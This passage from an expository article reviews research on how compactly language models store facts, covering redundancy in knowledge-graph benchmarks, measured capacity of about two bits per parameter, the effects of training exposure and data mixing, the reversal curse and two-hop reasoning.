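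Nearly all of this saving comes from the way Freebase recorded facts. Whenever someone added a fact with a reverse form, Freebase stored that one fact about the world twice, once in each direction, for example as (A Room With A View, directed by, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, director of, A Room With A View). Such pairs are even more common in WN18, a similar benchmark drawn from the English dictionary database WordNet, where 92.5% of the triples in the training set are reverses of each other.

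Akrami and colleagues also looked for relations that connect nearly the same pairs of entities. In FB15k, one relation gives a football player's position over his whole career, and another gives his position in a particular team. The two agree for most players, because most players keep the same position. This is a regularity in the world that could help a model, but regularities like this are rare among the duplicates. Of the 84 pairs of duplicate relations in FB15k, 80 involve at least one relation that Freebase created by joining two links into a shortcut. In YAGO3-10, another benchmark, "is affiliated to" and "plays for" together account for about 65% of the training triples and mostly repeat each other.

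Some relations hold between every member of one set and every member of another. Freebase records a climate for every city in every month, so 200 cities and 12 months would produce 2,400 triples. A rule and a list of 212 names would generate them all. Almost 10% of the relations in a Freebase snapshot from May 2013 were of this kind but contained less than 1% of its triples, so compressing them would hardly reduce the total.

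### What remains without the repeats

Toutanova and Chen built a harder version of FB15k, now known as FB15k-237. They took the 401 most common relations and compared the pairs of entities that each connects. If at least 97% of the pairs were the same, in either direction, they kept only one of the relations, which left 237. They also removed test triples whose entities had a direct link in the training set. The mean reciprocal rank of the program that used only direct links then fell from about 0.8 to 0.06. (This measure gives 1 for a correct first guess, ½ for a correct second guess, ⅓ for a correct third and so on, and averages the results.)

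Rules that combine several facts do better. The program AMIE searches a knowledge graph for such rules, for example, that people usually have the same citizenship as their parents. Akrami and colleagues found that AMIE's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.797 on FB15k to 0.308 on FB15k-237, and from 0.94 on WN18 to 0.357 on a version without the reverse triples. Most of the apparent predictability came from repetition, but a good deal remained.

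We can roughly convert this remaining predictability into bits. Without using text, Toutanova and Chen's best method for FB15k-237 put the correct entity among its first ten guesses 43% of the time. Choosing one of the 14,541 entities normally takes 13.8 bits. A code could use about one bit to record whether the answer is in the first ten, then 3.3 bits to identify it if it is, or 13.8 bits if it isn't. The average is 10.3 bits, about a quarter less. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the test removes other correct answers from the list before counting guesses.

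The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to describe the method itself, and there can be very many of them. On the original FB15k, the neural method worked best with 500 numbers for every entity and relation, or about 8 million in total. At 16 bits each, they take 130 million bits, thirteen times as many as the plain list of training triples takes.

### Counting the rules as well

A fair measurement has to include the length of the rules. *What is Normal, What is Strange, and What is Missing* (Belth, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) does this with KGist, a program that looks for the set of rules that gives the shortest two-part code for a knowledge graph. A typical rule is that books have authors and that authors have a country of birth. KGist first lists simple rules that apply somewhere in the graph and ranks them by how much of the graph they could describe. It then goes through the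 list a few times, adding a rule only if it shortens the total description. Finally, it combines rules that fit together.

Belth and colleagues tried KGist on NELL, which a program compiled from web pages, and on DBpedia and Yago, which come largely from Wikipedia. The best version of KGist gave these results:

| Knowledge graph | Triples | Bits without rules | Bits needed with rules | Triples covered by rules | Number of rules |
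|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 231,634 | 6.3 million | 64% | 75% | 573 |
| DBpedia | 2,862,489 | 119 million | 70% | 89% | 498 |
| Yago | 12,027,848 | 793 million | 75% | 85% | 32,670 |

The rules covered 89% of DBpedia's triples but saved only 30% of its bits, because a rule that covers a triple rarely determines it. For example, the rule that books have authors implies that *War and Peace* has one, but the description must still name Tolstoy, and most of the triple's information is in that name.

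Some of the saving comes from the types of the entities, such as "book" or "author", rather than from the triples. Each description includes these types, but a rule can make them unnecessary. For example, a rule that anyone who wrote a book is an author removes the need to record that Tolstoy is an author. Yago has 629,681 different types, and by KGist's formula they account for more than half of its 793 million bits. The savings in the table therefore reflect both regularities among facts and regularities in how the databases classify things.

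Rules help only if they are chosen carefully. When Belth and colleagues took the rules that applied most often, the description of NELL nearly doubled in length and that of Yago became about nine times as long. Many of these rules covered the same triples, so the code described them repeatedly.

KGist's figures are upper limits on the joint minimum, and a better code could almost certainly lower them. In DBpedia, its formula uses 19.9 bits to encode how many authors a book has, though most books have only one or two. It then identifies each author from among all 976,404 entities, even though the rule has narrowed the choice to authors. KGist also can't express rules like AMIE's about parents and citizenship, which predict particular values. And it can't try every set of rules, since a million candidate rules can form 2^1,000,000 sets.

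Gaps in the databases also raise the figures. Most US states in NELL have a sports team, but NELL lists none for Pennsylvania, which has several. KGist needs extra bits to mark Pennsylvania as an exception because of this error. A complete and correct database would contain more facts but might need fewer bits per fact.

### Companies outside the training data

A business register contains far more numbers and dates than these knowledge graphs. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a table of 10 million Chinese companies with 22 fields, including name, founding date, capital, coordinates and several registration numbers. They trained small language models to fill in one field at a time from the company's name, then tested them on the same fields for companies that weren't in the training data. An answer counted as correct only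 if it matched the table exactly.

These models could not have memorised the answers, so any success above the base rates must come from patterns that the companies share. A model with half a billion parameters that learned 4.3 million facts from scratch got 30% of the new answers right. Lu and colleagues got 33% when they started from a model already trained on ordinary text. General knowledge of language helped a little, but most of the useful patterns seem to have been in the table.

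The company names contained most of the clues. If a name included "Zhangjiajie", a city in Hunan, the model could give the longitude of another Zhangjiajie company it had seen in training, which was sometimes exactly right and sometimes only close. The line of business roughly indicated registered capital. A fruit shop usually had between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, while an investment company had between 10 million and a billion. The name often indicated the company's legal type too.

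A company's name gives hardly any hint of its registration number, except perhaps for digits that stand for a district. Lu and colleagues conclude that when names and values are barely correlated, a model has to memorise each fact individually.

The 30% does not measure how much of the register a model can do without. A model can get some answers right without any clue. If most companies are open, for example, it can do well on the "status" field by always answering "open". The easy fields also tend to contain few bits, whereas a registration number with 13 random digits takes 43. Even the correct region gives only part of a longitude. China spans about 62 degrees, so a longitude with six decimals takes up to 26 bits, and narrowing it to one degree saves only 6 of them.

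However, the test misses regularities between the fields of a single company. The register gives a company's type, its status and its representative's title both in words and as codes. It also has two sets of coordinates from different maps. A model given only the company's name couldn't use these repeats. In other experiments, Lu and colleagues tested whether models save space when they have to memorise both versions.

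They also found that the loss on unseen companies kept falling, roughly as a power law, as the number of training facts grew. This loss is an upper limit on the average information left in a value for someone who knows the company's name and the training data. A larger register would therefore look more predictable than a small one, because a model would see more companies in each city and line of business. But the curve must flatten out, because a model can't learn the random digits of a registration number from other companies, however many it sees. The fitted formula has no floor, so it wrongly implies that the loss would eventually approach zero.

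People's names probably contain similar clues to their sex, nationality and decade of birth, but these clues can't save many bits. Sex accounts for only 1 of the 47.6 bits in each of Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies. Knowing the decade of birth would save another 4.3 bits, but specifying the exact date would still take almost 12 bits.

### Facts that the databases leave out

The savings measured on knowledge graphs may not apply to everything a language model learns, because the graphs contain an unusual selection of facts. The builders of FB15k left out attributes such as dates and proper nouns, according to *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), though YAGO3-10 does keep text attributes, according to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020). FB15k also includes only entities and relations that appear at least 100 times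 in Freebase. A well-known film with hundreds of links to actors and awards has more facts that rules might predict than an obscure one with a title and a release date.

KGist's totals don't even count the names of the entities. Its code refers to Tolstoy by a number, so the description doesn't include the letters of his name. A language model has to learn the names too, and they are hard to predict from anything else.

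More arbitrary facts would lower the share of bits that rules save, as the phone numbers did in the eight imaginary countries. Describing DBpedia without rules takes 119 million bits, and KGist's rules save about 36 million of them, or 30%. If each of the 976,404 entities also had five arbitrary 16-bit facts, each about the size of a birth date, the description without rules would grow to 197 million bits. The rules would still save 36 million bits, but that would be only 18% of the total.

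## What random facts cost a model to store

When an experimenter draws every fact at random, the fewest bits that can store the facts together equals the sum of the bits each fact needs separately, and this number is known exactly. Any extra space a model needs is then due to the model and its training. Most measurements of storage therefore use invented facts. They report a *capacity ratio*, the bits of factual knowledge a model stores divided by its number of parameters.

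### From losses to bits

Anya Briar Forger, one of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, was born on October 2, 1996 and worked at Meta Platforms. Most of the words in a biography, such as "was born on", contain no knowledge about her. The researchers therefore counted only the loss on the tokens (words or pieces of words) that spell out her name and facts such as her birth date and employer. A date takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, so the losses have to be added, not averaged.

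Naming one of the 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits. If a model gives the right city a probability of 25%, a reader with access to the model needs only 2 bits to identify it. The model therefore stores the other 5.6 bits, even if it gives another city a higher probability and would answer wrongly.

For N people, with both losses converted to bits, the total under Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem is

stored bits = N·(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N·(log₂ S₀ − value loss),

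where N₀ is the 160 million possible names and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of values, so log₂ S₀ = 47.6. A model that knows which names and values are possible, but guesses evenly among them, scores zero. The name loss can't fall below log₂ N even in a perfect model, because nothing indicates whose biography will come next.

With a million people, storing every name and value perfectly takes 7.3 bits per person for the name and 47.6 for the values. If a model with 20 million parameters has memorized every name but has a loss of 14.4 bits per person on the values, it stores 40.5 bits per person. Its capacity ratio is 40.5 million bits divided by 20 million parameters, or about 2 bits per parameter.

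### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly used a slightly modernised version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design. Their models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and their datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared in training 1,000 times, called *exposures*, usually in different words. The best capacity ratio was always at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything.

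There is less evidence for the largest datasets. For each dataset of more than a million people, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model size, chosen to put the model close to 2 bits per parameter. Training on ten million people took eight and a half days on 64 GPUs.

They extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But they didn't measure how much knowledge those texts contain. They estimate that the texts total 20.5 billion words, so the claim holds only if each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average.

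The ratio hardly depended on what the facts looked like. It stayed at 2 or above when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with random strings, varying the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of possible strings from 10 to 10,000. It was slightly lower when every person had one biography in fixed words, and also when another language model rewrote each biography 40 times. Storing a fact in 40 wordings therefore doesn't take 40 times the space.

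A model can't always use the bits it stores in this sense. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models to answer questions such as "What is Anya's birthday?" about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Models trained on varied wordings answered nearly as well as they completed the original sentences, except at the limit of their capacity, where total accuracy was 1.2 times lower. Models trained on fixed wordings could complete the sentences but answered almost none of the questions.

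Fewer exposures lower the ratio. After 100 exposures it was only about 1 bit per parameter. Lu and colleagues found a similar dependence with real facts from their register of Chinese companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it can reproduce at least 95% exactly, and fitted the curve

C = C* − a·e^(−bE),

where E is the number of passes over the data, C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and a and b are constants. Below about 35 passes, the model could hardly memorise facts accurately at all, and its capacity levelled off at about 1,000. As a check, they gave a model 10% more facts than C* and trained it for 3,000 passes. It still failed to memorise them all.

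Architecture matters much less than training time. With 1,000 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li found that LLaMA and Mistral models stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2. So did GPT-2 without its MLP layers, where researchers often think transformers store facts. With 100 exposures, LLaMA and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and GPT-2 without MLP layers stored at least 1.5 times less. A mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few of its sub-networks for each token, used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, counting all its parameters.

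### How full the weights are

A trained parameter usually takes up 16 bits of computer memory, so 2 bits of knowledge fill an eighth of it. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of their trained models to 8 bits each, the capacity ratio hardly changed, so at least half of the original 16 bits were unnecessary for recalling the facts. But rounding to 4 bits reduced the ratio to 0.7 bits per parameter.

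At best, Allen-Zhu and Li's models therefore stored information equal to a quarter of their raw bits, at 8-bit precision. At 4 bits, the share was about 18%. They describe the quarter as "only 1/4 away" from the theoretical maximum, but reaching that maximum would require storing four times as much. They rounded the weights only after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may require rounding during training as well.

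The number of parameters a model needs is closely proportional to the number of random bits it has to store. The ratio has stayed near 2 bits per parameter over a 500-fold range of model sizes. But the parameters take up far more space than the counting bound requires. A million random birthdates contain 14.8 million bits, which fit in a 1.85-megabyte file. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs 7.4 million parameters to store them, which take up 7.4 megabytes at 8-bit precision and 14.8 megabytes at 16-bit.

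Nobody has shown that the remaining three quarters are wasted. Unlike a bare list of dates, the weights also have to produce the right person's date in response to differently worded sentences.

### Other tasks, other constants

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure. They trained GPT-style models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters on uniformly random data, in which there is nothing to learn except the data itself. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models used 16 bits for each parameter, according to *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, a summary of the work, so the memorised data filled between a fifth and a quarter of the space.

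Having to learn English sentences doesn't explain why models trained on biographies have a lower ratio than models trained on random data. The sentences don't count as information, whereas every random token does, but Allen-Zhu and Li drew them from a fixed stock of templates. Learning those templates should take a smaller share of a larger model, so the ratio should climb towards 3.6 as models grow, but it doesn't. The variety of wordings can't explain the difference either, since fixed wordings gave a slightly lower ratio.

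The more likely explanation is that the two tasks require different kinds of recall. A model trained on a random string has to continue a sequence it has seen before, while one trained on biographies has to connect a name of several tokens to six separate values. But the two studies also differ in how they trained their models and defined memorisation, and nobody seems to have varied these one at a time.

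*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with a different task, in which small transformers memorised random labels. Across six model widths, each additional parameter added 0.78 bits of capacity. These models were tiny (the smallest stored about 4,900 bits), so the figure may not carry over to larger ones. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size in all of these experiments, but the ratio varied more than fourfold, from 0.78 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so a ratio measured on one task needs checking before it is applied to another.

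### Why a logarithmic law agrees with a linear one

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report a result in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that seems to contradict all of this. They found that a transformer's width, the number of components in the vector that represents each token, has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They conclude from this that language models may have substantially more capacity for knowledge than earlier measurements suggested.

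Their facts were random triples with three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities, each of which had its own token. The model saw an entity and a relation and had to name the right object. For each of 11 dataset sizes, Basareh and colleagues searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn every fact without error. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures, and made 60 attempts to find the best training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules. The widths fitted the formula

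d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

where N is the number of facts. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law.

The width is only part of a model's size, because the model also has a table with one vector for every entity. In the largest case, with 49,920 facts, the table had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 parameters, and the rest of the model had 4,617. The facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the 4,617 parameters outside the table could hold at most about 148,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the table.

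A constant capacity ratio would predict a logarithmic width. Each entity has three facts, and choosing the object of each from 16,640 candidates takes 14 bits, which makes 42 bits per entity. Divided among the 19 numbers in the entity's vector, that is 2.2 bits per number. Adding entities adds candidates, so the bits per entity grow with the logarithm of the number of entities. The vector has to lengthen at about the same rate, and the table also gains a row for each new entity.

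Basareh and colleagues counted all parameters and found that their models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest sizes, where the ratio seemed to be levelling off. This is almost the same as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, although Basareh and colleagues used up to 40 times as many exposures and searched much more thoroughly for good training settings. This agreement is good evidence that about 2 bits per parameter is close to the limit for facts of this kind with current training methods.

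A real language model can't add a token for every new person, so it has to store most of its facts outside the table. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45, and about three quarters of its parameters were outside the table. By the same count as before, the first model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8. The other parts of a transformer can therefore store facts nearly as densely as the table.

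Training settings can badly distort such measurements. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the required width followed a power law, and the number of parameters outside the table grew roughly as N^1.5. Doubling the number of facts would therefore have required nearly three times as many of these parameters. Adding layers also increased capacity less than proportionally, but the deeper models needed most of the training budget to converge, so longer training might have improved them.

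Kajitsuka and Sato proved, as Basareh and colleagues report, that a transformer can memorise N facts with on the order of √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million yes-or-no facts, this suggests about 1,000 parameters. The facts still contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 1,000 bits, which is far more precision than parameters have in any practical model.

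### Crowded training data

The experiments so far trained models only on text about the facts being measured. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing in junk text. One eighth of the training text described the people of interest, and the rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored one twentieth as much about the people of interest as a model trained without junk.

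Longer training made up for some of the loss. With junk in the data, the capacity ratio after 300 exposures was 3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk. It was 1.5 times lower after 600 exposures and 1.3 times lower after 1,000. At 1,000 exposures, the ratio was still only about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with 2 for clean data.

The junk seems to have slowed down learning. It can't have crowded out the useful facts by filling the model, since the model learned almost none of it. When the junk repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm. At 100 exposures, junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when every useful biography began with a special token. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect as the token in real training data.

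Competition for space can also matter if the model can learn the other data in the mixture. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares training on a mixture to packing a knapsack, because the model has to use its limited capacity where it reduces the total loss most. The best allocation can change abruptly as the model grows or the proportions of the mixture shift. Even extensive training on biographies has little effect until a threshold is passed, after which the model memorises many more of them.

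Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model correctly recalls fewer of them than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse if some facts appear much more often than others.

One plausible reason is that training minimises the loss, not the number of wrong answers. A model with room for 100 million bits, trained on 10 million facts of 20 bits each, could store half of the facts perfectly and nothing about the others. Or it could store 10 bits about every fact, which narrows each answer to about 1,000 candidates but almost never gives the right one. The average loss is 10 bits per fact either way, so minimising the loss does not favour the first option.

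Ye and colleagues' remedy is to remove some facts from the training data and even out how often the others appear, using only the training loss to choose. With synthetic facts, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. When they trained a 110-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text this way, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data. The match reflects the larger model's inefficient use of its parameters as much as the merits of pruning.

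*The Cost of Compression* tested overload in existing language models. It assigned a random digit to each of up to 28,672 made-up entities, then trained the models on these facts with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the *rank* determines how many weights are added. Guessing the digit would give an error rate of 90%. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, had the following error rates on facts it had been trained on:

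| LoRA rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

More facts led to more errors, and more added weights delayed them, as the theory predicts. But these figures probably don't show a limit on storage. The 28,672 digits contain only about 95,000 bits, which would fit in fewer than 50,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Even at rank 4, a model of this size has roughly three million added weights. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training (in two sentences over ten passes), compared with 100 or 1,000 times in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so the models may not have had time to learn the facts. The paper also warns against equating rank with a number of bits.

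Error rates also depended on how the question was worded. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on 2,048 facts, had an error rate of 5.2% on direct questions and 19.6% on paraphrases. A capacity estimate based on direct questions would therefore overstate what that model can reliably answer.

In another test, each base fact determined the answers to ten questions. With 8,192 questions from about 820 base facts, the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when all 8,192 answers were independent. The model still seems to have stored more than the base facts, because its error rate was 56.3% on 28,672 questions from 2,868 base facts but only 8.3% on 2,048 independent facts. The difference between 2,868 and 2,048 facts seems too small to explain that gap.

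### The size of a model that knows Wikidata

Lu and colleagues estimated how large a model would need to be to memorise Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They trained models of several sizes on Wikidata triples for 100 passes and found that capacity again grew linearly with model size. Extending this trend to 15 billion triples, which they take to be all of Wikidata, they estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters, not counting the embedding table. They conclude that memorising all public facts in ordinary training is almost implausible.

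The 15 billion is probably much too high as a count of distinct facts. Lu and colleagues cite a Wikidata property page for it and don't explain what it counts. Wikidata's database format splits a statement such as (France, capital, Paris) into several triples, which record its value, its rank and its references. It also stores names and descriptions in every language as triples. If, for example, only one triple in ten were a distinct statement, the same line would give 100 billion parameters instead of 1,000 billion.

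The estimate also depends on training on each fact 100 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, going from 100 exposures to 1,000 doubled the capacity ratio, which would halve the size of the model needed. Getting enough exposures may be harder than building a large enough model, since obscure facts seldom appear 100 times in ordinary text, while Basareh and colleagues already describe transformers as scaling to trillions of parameters.

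The line implies about 67 parameters per triple. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, so at that rate each triple takes about 67 bits. Picking one value from 100 million equally likely ones takes only 26.6 bits. Some of the difference may come from long values such as names and numbers, and some from requiring 95% of the answers to be exactly right.

The extrapolation also extends the line by a factor of more than 3,000, since the largest model that Lu and colleagues describe has 308 million parameters outside its embedding table. According to the line, a model of that size can hold about 4.6 million triples, or 0.03% of the 15 billion. If they drew the triples at random, then for a sampled triple that follows from one other triple, the chance that the other was also sampled was only about 1 in 3,000. The models had few opportunities to save space by connecting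 related facts, so the estimate is closer to the space needed to store each Wikidata fact separately than to the minimum needed to store them all together.

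## Whether models save space on facts that follow from others

A model can't save space on random facts, because none of them follows from the others. To find out whether models save space when they can, researchers have to train them on facts that do follow from one another and check whether these take up less room than unrelated facts. Lu and colleagues did this with their register of Chinese companies, which contains several kinds of redundancy.

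Extra facts compete for room whether or not they are redundant, so the experiment needs a control. Lu and colleagues trained one model on two sets of facts about the same companies, such as each company's registration number and which company each number belongs to. They trained another model of the same size on just as many facts but took the second set from other companies, so that neither set helped with the other. If models save space on redundant facts, the first model should get more facts right. Each model trained for 1,000 passes over its training data, by which time it had almost stopped improving.

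Learning facts in both directions showed no sign of saving space. A model with 41 million parameters was trained on 200,000 facts in each direction about companies' registration numbers, social credit numbers and legal representatives. It remembered a similar share of them whether the reversed questions concerned the same companies or different ones. That share was less than half of what it remembered when trained on one direction alone. Splitting a fixed capacity between twice as many facts should roughly halve the share remembered, so the two directions seem to have interfered with each other.

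However, even a model that stored each pair once, as a plain list, would have shown only a modest saving over the control. A forward question contains the company's name, so the model never has to produce it, but a reverse question asks for the name. With either version of the training data, the model therefore has to store 200,000 numbers and 200,000 names. The redundant version saves space only on the matching between them, which the model can store once instead of twice. By a rough count, the matching takes 16 bits per company, while a 13-digit registration number takes up to 43 bits and the name adds more.

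Models clearly shared storage between correlated attributes of the same company. A 20-million-parameter model that learned the types of 400,000 companies both in words and as codes was more accurate than a model of the same size that learned only one version, even though it had twice as many facts to learn. The same happened with the title of a company's representative and the code for that title, whereas unrelated attributes made each other harder to learn. The model needs only a short table to translate types into codes. Learning the codes also gives it more practice at telling a company's type from its name, which may be why its accuracy rose rather than stayed the same.

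Lu and colleagues also tested facts that follow from two others, using the difference between two companies' longitudes or founding dates. A 30-million-parameter model learned 200,000 single values and 200,000 differences. The differences took up about as much space when they followed from the single values as when they were about other companies.

This has at least two possible explanations besides a failure to share. Some longitudes in the register have 13 decimal places, and a tiny model trained only on company facts may never learn to subtract such numbers. The model was also badly overloaded. In another of their experiments, a model of this size learned only 20.9% of 200,000 longitudes exactly. If it did no better here, it had learned both longitudes exactly for only about 4% of pairs and couldn't have calculated the exact difference for the rest.

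Lu and colleagues conclude that models store redundant facts efficiently only when the facts have the same direction and structure. They have good evidence that models can share storage in that case, but weaker evidence that models can't do so for reverses and differences.

### Facts learned in one direction

Other researchers found the same trouble with reversed facts in much larger models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that contained the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of questions that contained the name.

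The model had the same problem with facts that put the name first. Given the description, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so learning the fact in one order saved no bits in the other. Berglund and colleagues tried other models and training settings, more facts, and extra examples that appeared in both orders, but none of this helped.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It could name the child when given the parent in only 33% of these pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 has no difficulty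 with the logic, though, since it can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blame the order in which models learn to predict words. The probability of a two-word text can be written in two ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁)·p(x₂|x₁) = p(x₂)·p(x₁|x₂).

The left-to-right and right-to-left factorizations of p(x₁, x₂) are equal for any true probability distribution, but ordinary training only rewards a model for learning the left-to-right one. A model can therefore learn p(x₂|x₁) perfectly while its estimate of p(x₁|x₂) remains useless.

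The weights may still contain the information. By Bayes' rule, p(x₁|x₂) is proportional to p(x₁)·p(x₂|x₁), so someone with access to the model could try every name stored in the model and see which one makes the description most likely. This search would recover the reversed fact from a single stored copy, but the model doesn't run it when it answers a question directly.

Kitouni and colleagues tested other ways of training. In a task with made-up keys and values, an ordinary model could retrieve every value from its key but no key from its value. Training it on the same text with all the tokens reversed didn't help, because this also reversed any name made of several tokens. A model trained to fill in gaps of every size, anywhere in the text, answered all the questions in both directions. After this training on synthetic biographies of 10,000 people, a model could recall 68% of names from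 birth dates, up from 0%. The backward answers kept improving long after the forward ones had reached 100% accuracy.

Better recall doesn't necessarily mean more compact storage. A model trained to fill in gaps is directly trained to predict names from dates, so it may store that mapping too. Ruling this out requires measuring how many facts the model can hold, as Lu and colleagues did.

The order of prediction can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary transformer can learn to reverse facts under the right conditions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, gave every entity its own token, so that no name had to be put together from pieces. They trained models on six pairs of opposite relations. For some entities the models saw each fact in both directions, which let them learn the rule, and for others they saw only one direction. Tested on the missing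 direction, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (These are the best scores from any point in training, so they are slightly flattering.)

Wang and Sun argue that normal language models fail to reverse facts because they have no single representation of a person. A model builds one representation in its early layers when it reads a name and another in its late layers when it is about to produce the name, and nothing forces the two to match. So what it learns about Mary Stone as an answer doesn't carry over to questions about her. Overlapping names make this worse, because learning about one Mary also changes what the model has stored about the others. They built a model that predicts representations of entities instead of words. It could reverse facts, but its accuracy fell as more people shared each first or last name.

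### Recall or storage

The reversal curse might also be a failure to retrieve facts the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and tested whether it could complete the passage. They then asked about the fact in both directions, for example where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

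Among the facts that GPT-5 had stored, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions. In a multiple-choice test, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. GPT-5's gap also shrank from 9 percentage points to 2 when it could write out its reasoning before answering. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the connection in both directions and fail only to recall it.

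The results support a failure of recall, but they don't show that the models store the connection in both directions. When a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists several bands, a model that has stored only where each band first played can check them one by one and pick Oasis. Writing out thoughts may help in the same way, since the model can name a few candidates and test them. When Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities of the names, their model couldn't do this because the prompt contained only the description. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with models storing the fact once, in one direction.

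Wikipedia facts are also a less strict test than invented ones. GPT-5 has probably read many of them in both orders, so some of its correct reversed answers may come from a second stored copy. A model saves space if it stores a fact once and can recall it in either direction, but not if it needs a separate copy for each. Accuracy can be the same in both cases, so we have to measure capacity to find out whether the model saves space.

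### Who is Bob's mother's boss?

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used models' storage capacity to infer how they store facts that follow from two others. They invented people and gave each one 17 relations to others, such as mother, boss and best friend, and four other attributes. They assigned these at random, so someone's "child" need not have that person as a "parent". A question like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" takes two steps, or *hops*, and its answer always follows from two of the stored facts.

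Among 1,000 people there are 17,000 relations but 289,000 two-hop questions that end in another person. Picking one of 1,000 people takes just under 10 bits. Leaving aside names and other attributes, the space a model needs depends on how it finds the answers:

| How the model answers two-hop questions | Bits with 17 relations | Bits with 4 relations |
|---|---|---|
| It stores every answer | 2,880,000 | 159,000 |
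| It uses one table of relations twice | 169,000 | 40,000 |
| It holds two copies of the table and uses each once | 339,000 | 80,000 |

Using one table twice comes closest to the joint minimum, but a transformer is badly suited to it. Information passes through the layers once, from first to last, before the model produces a word. By the time the model has identified Bob's mother, it may already be past the layers that store who her boss is. Storing a second copy of the table in later layers solves the problem but doubles the storage needed.

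The differences are large enough to affect how big a model must be. At the usual 2 bits per parameter, a model with 500,000 parameters can hold about a million bits. That is ample room for two copies of the table for 1,000 people, but only enough to store about a third of the two-hop answers individually.

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 people, until their loss had almost stopped falling. They then calculated how many bits each model must contain under each of the three schemes. The results came closest to 2 bits per parameter if the models held two copies of the table. Johnston and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive, because it assumes that the models store 2 bits per parameter. With the same training settings, their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-hop questions. If that is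 the real limit, the models had room for about 1.6 copies, so some of the facts may have been shared.

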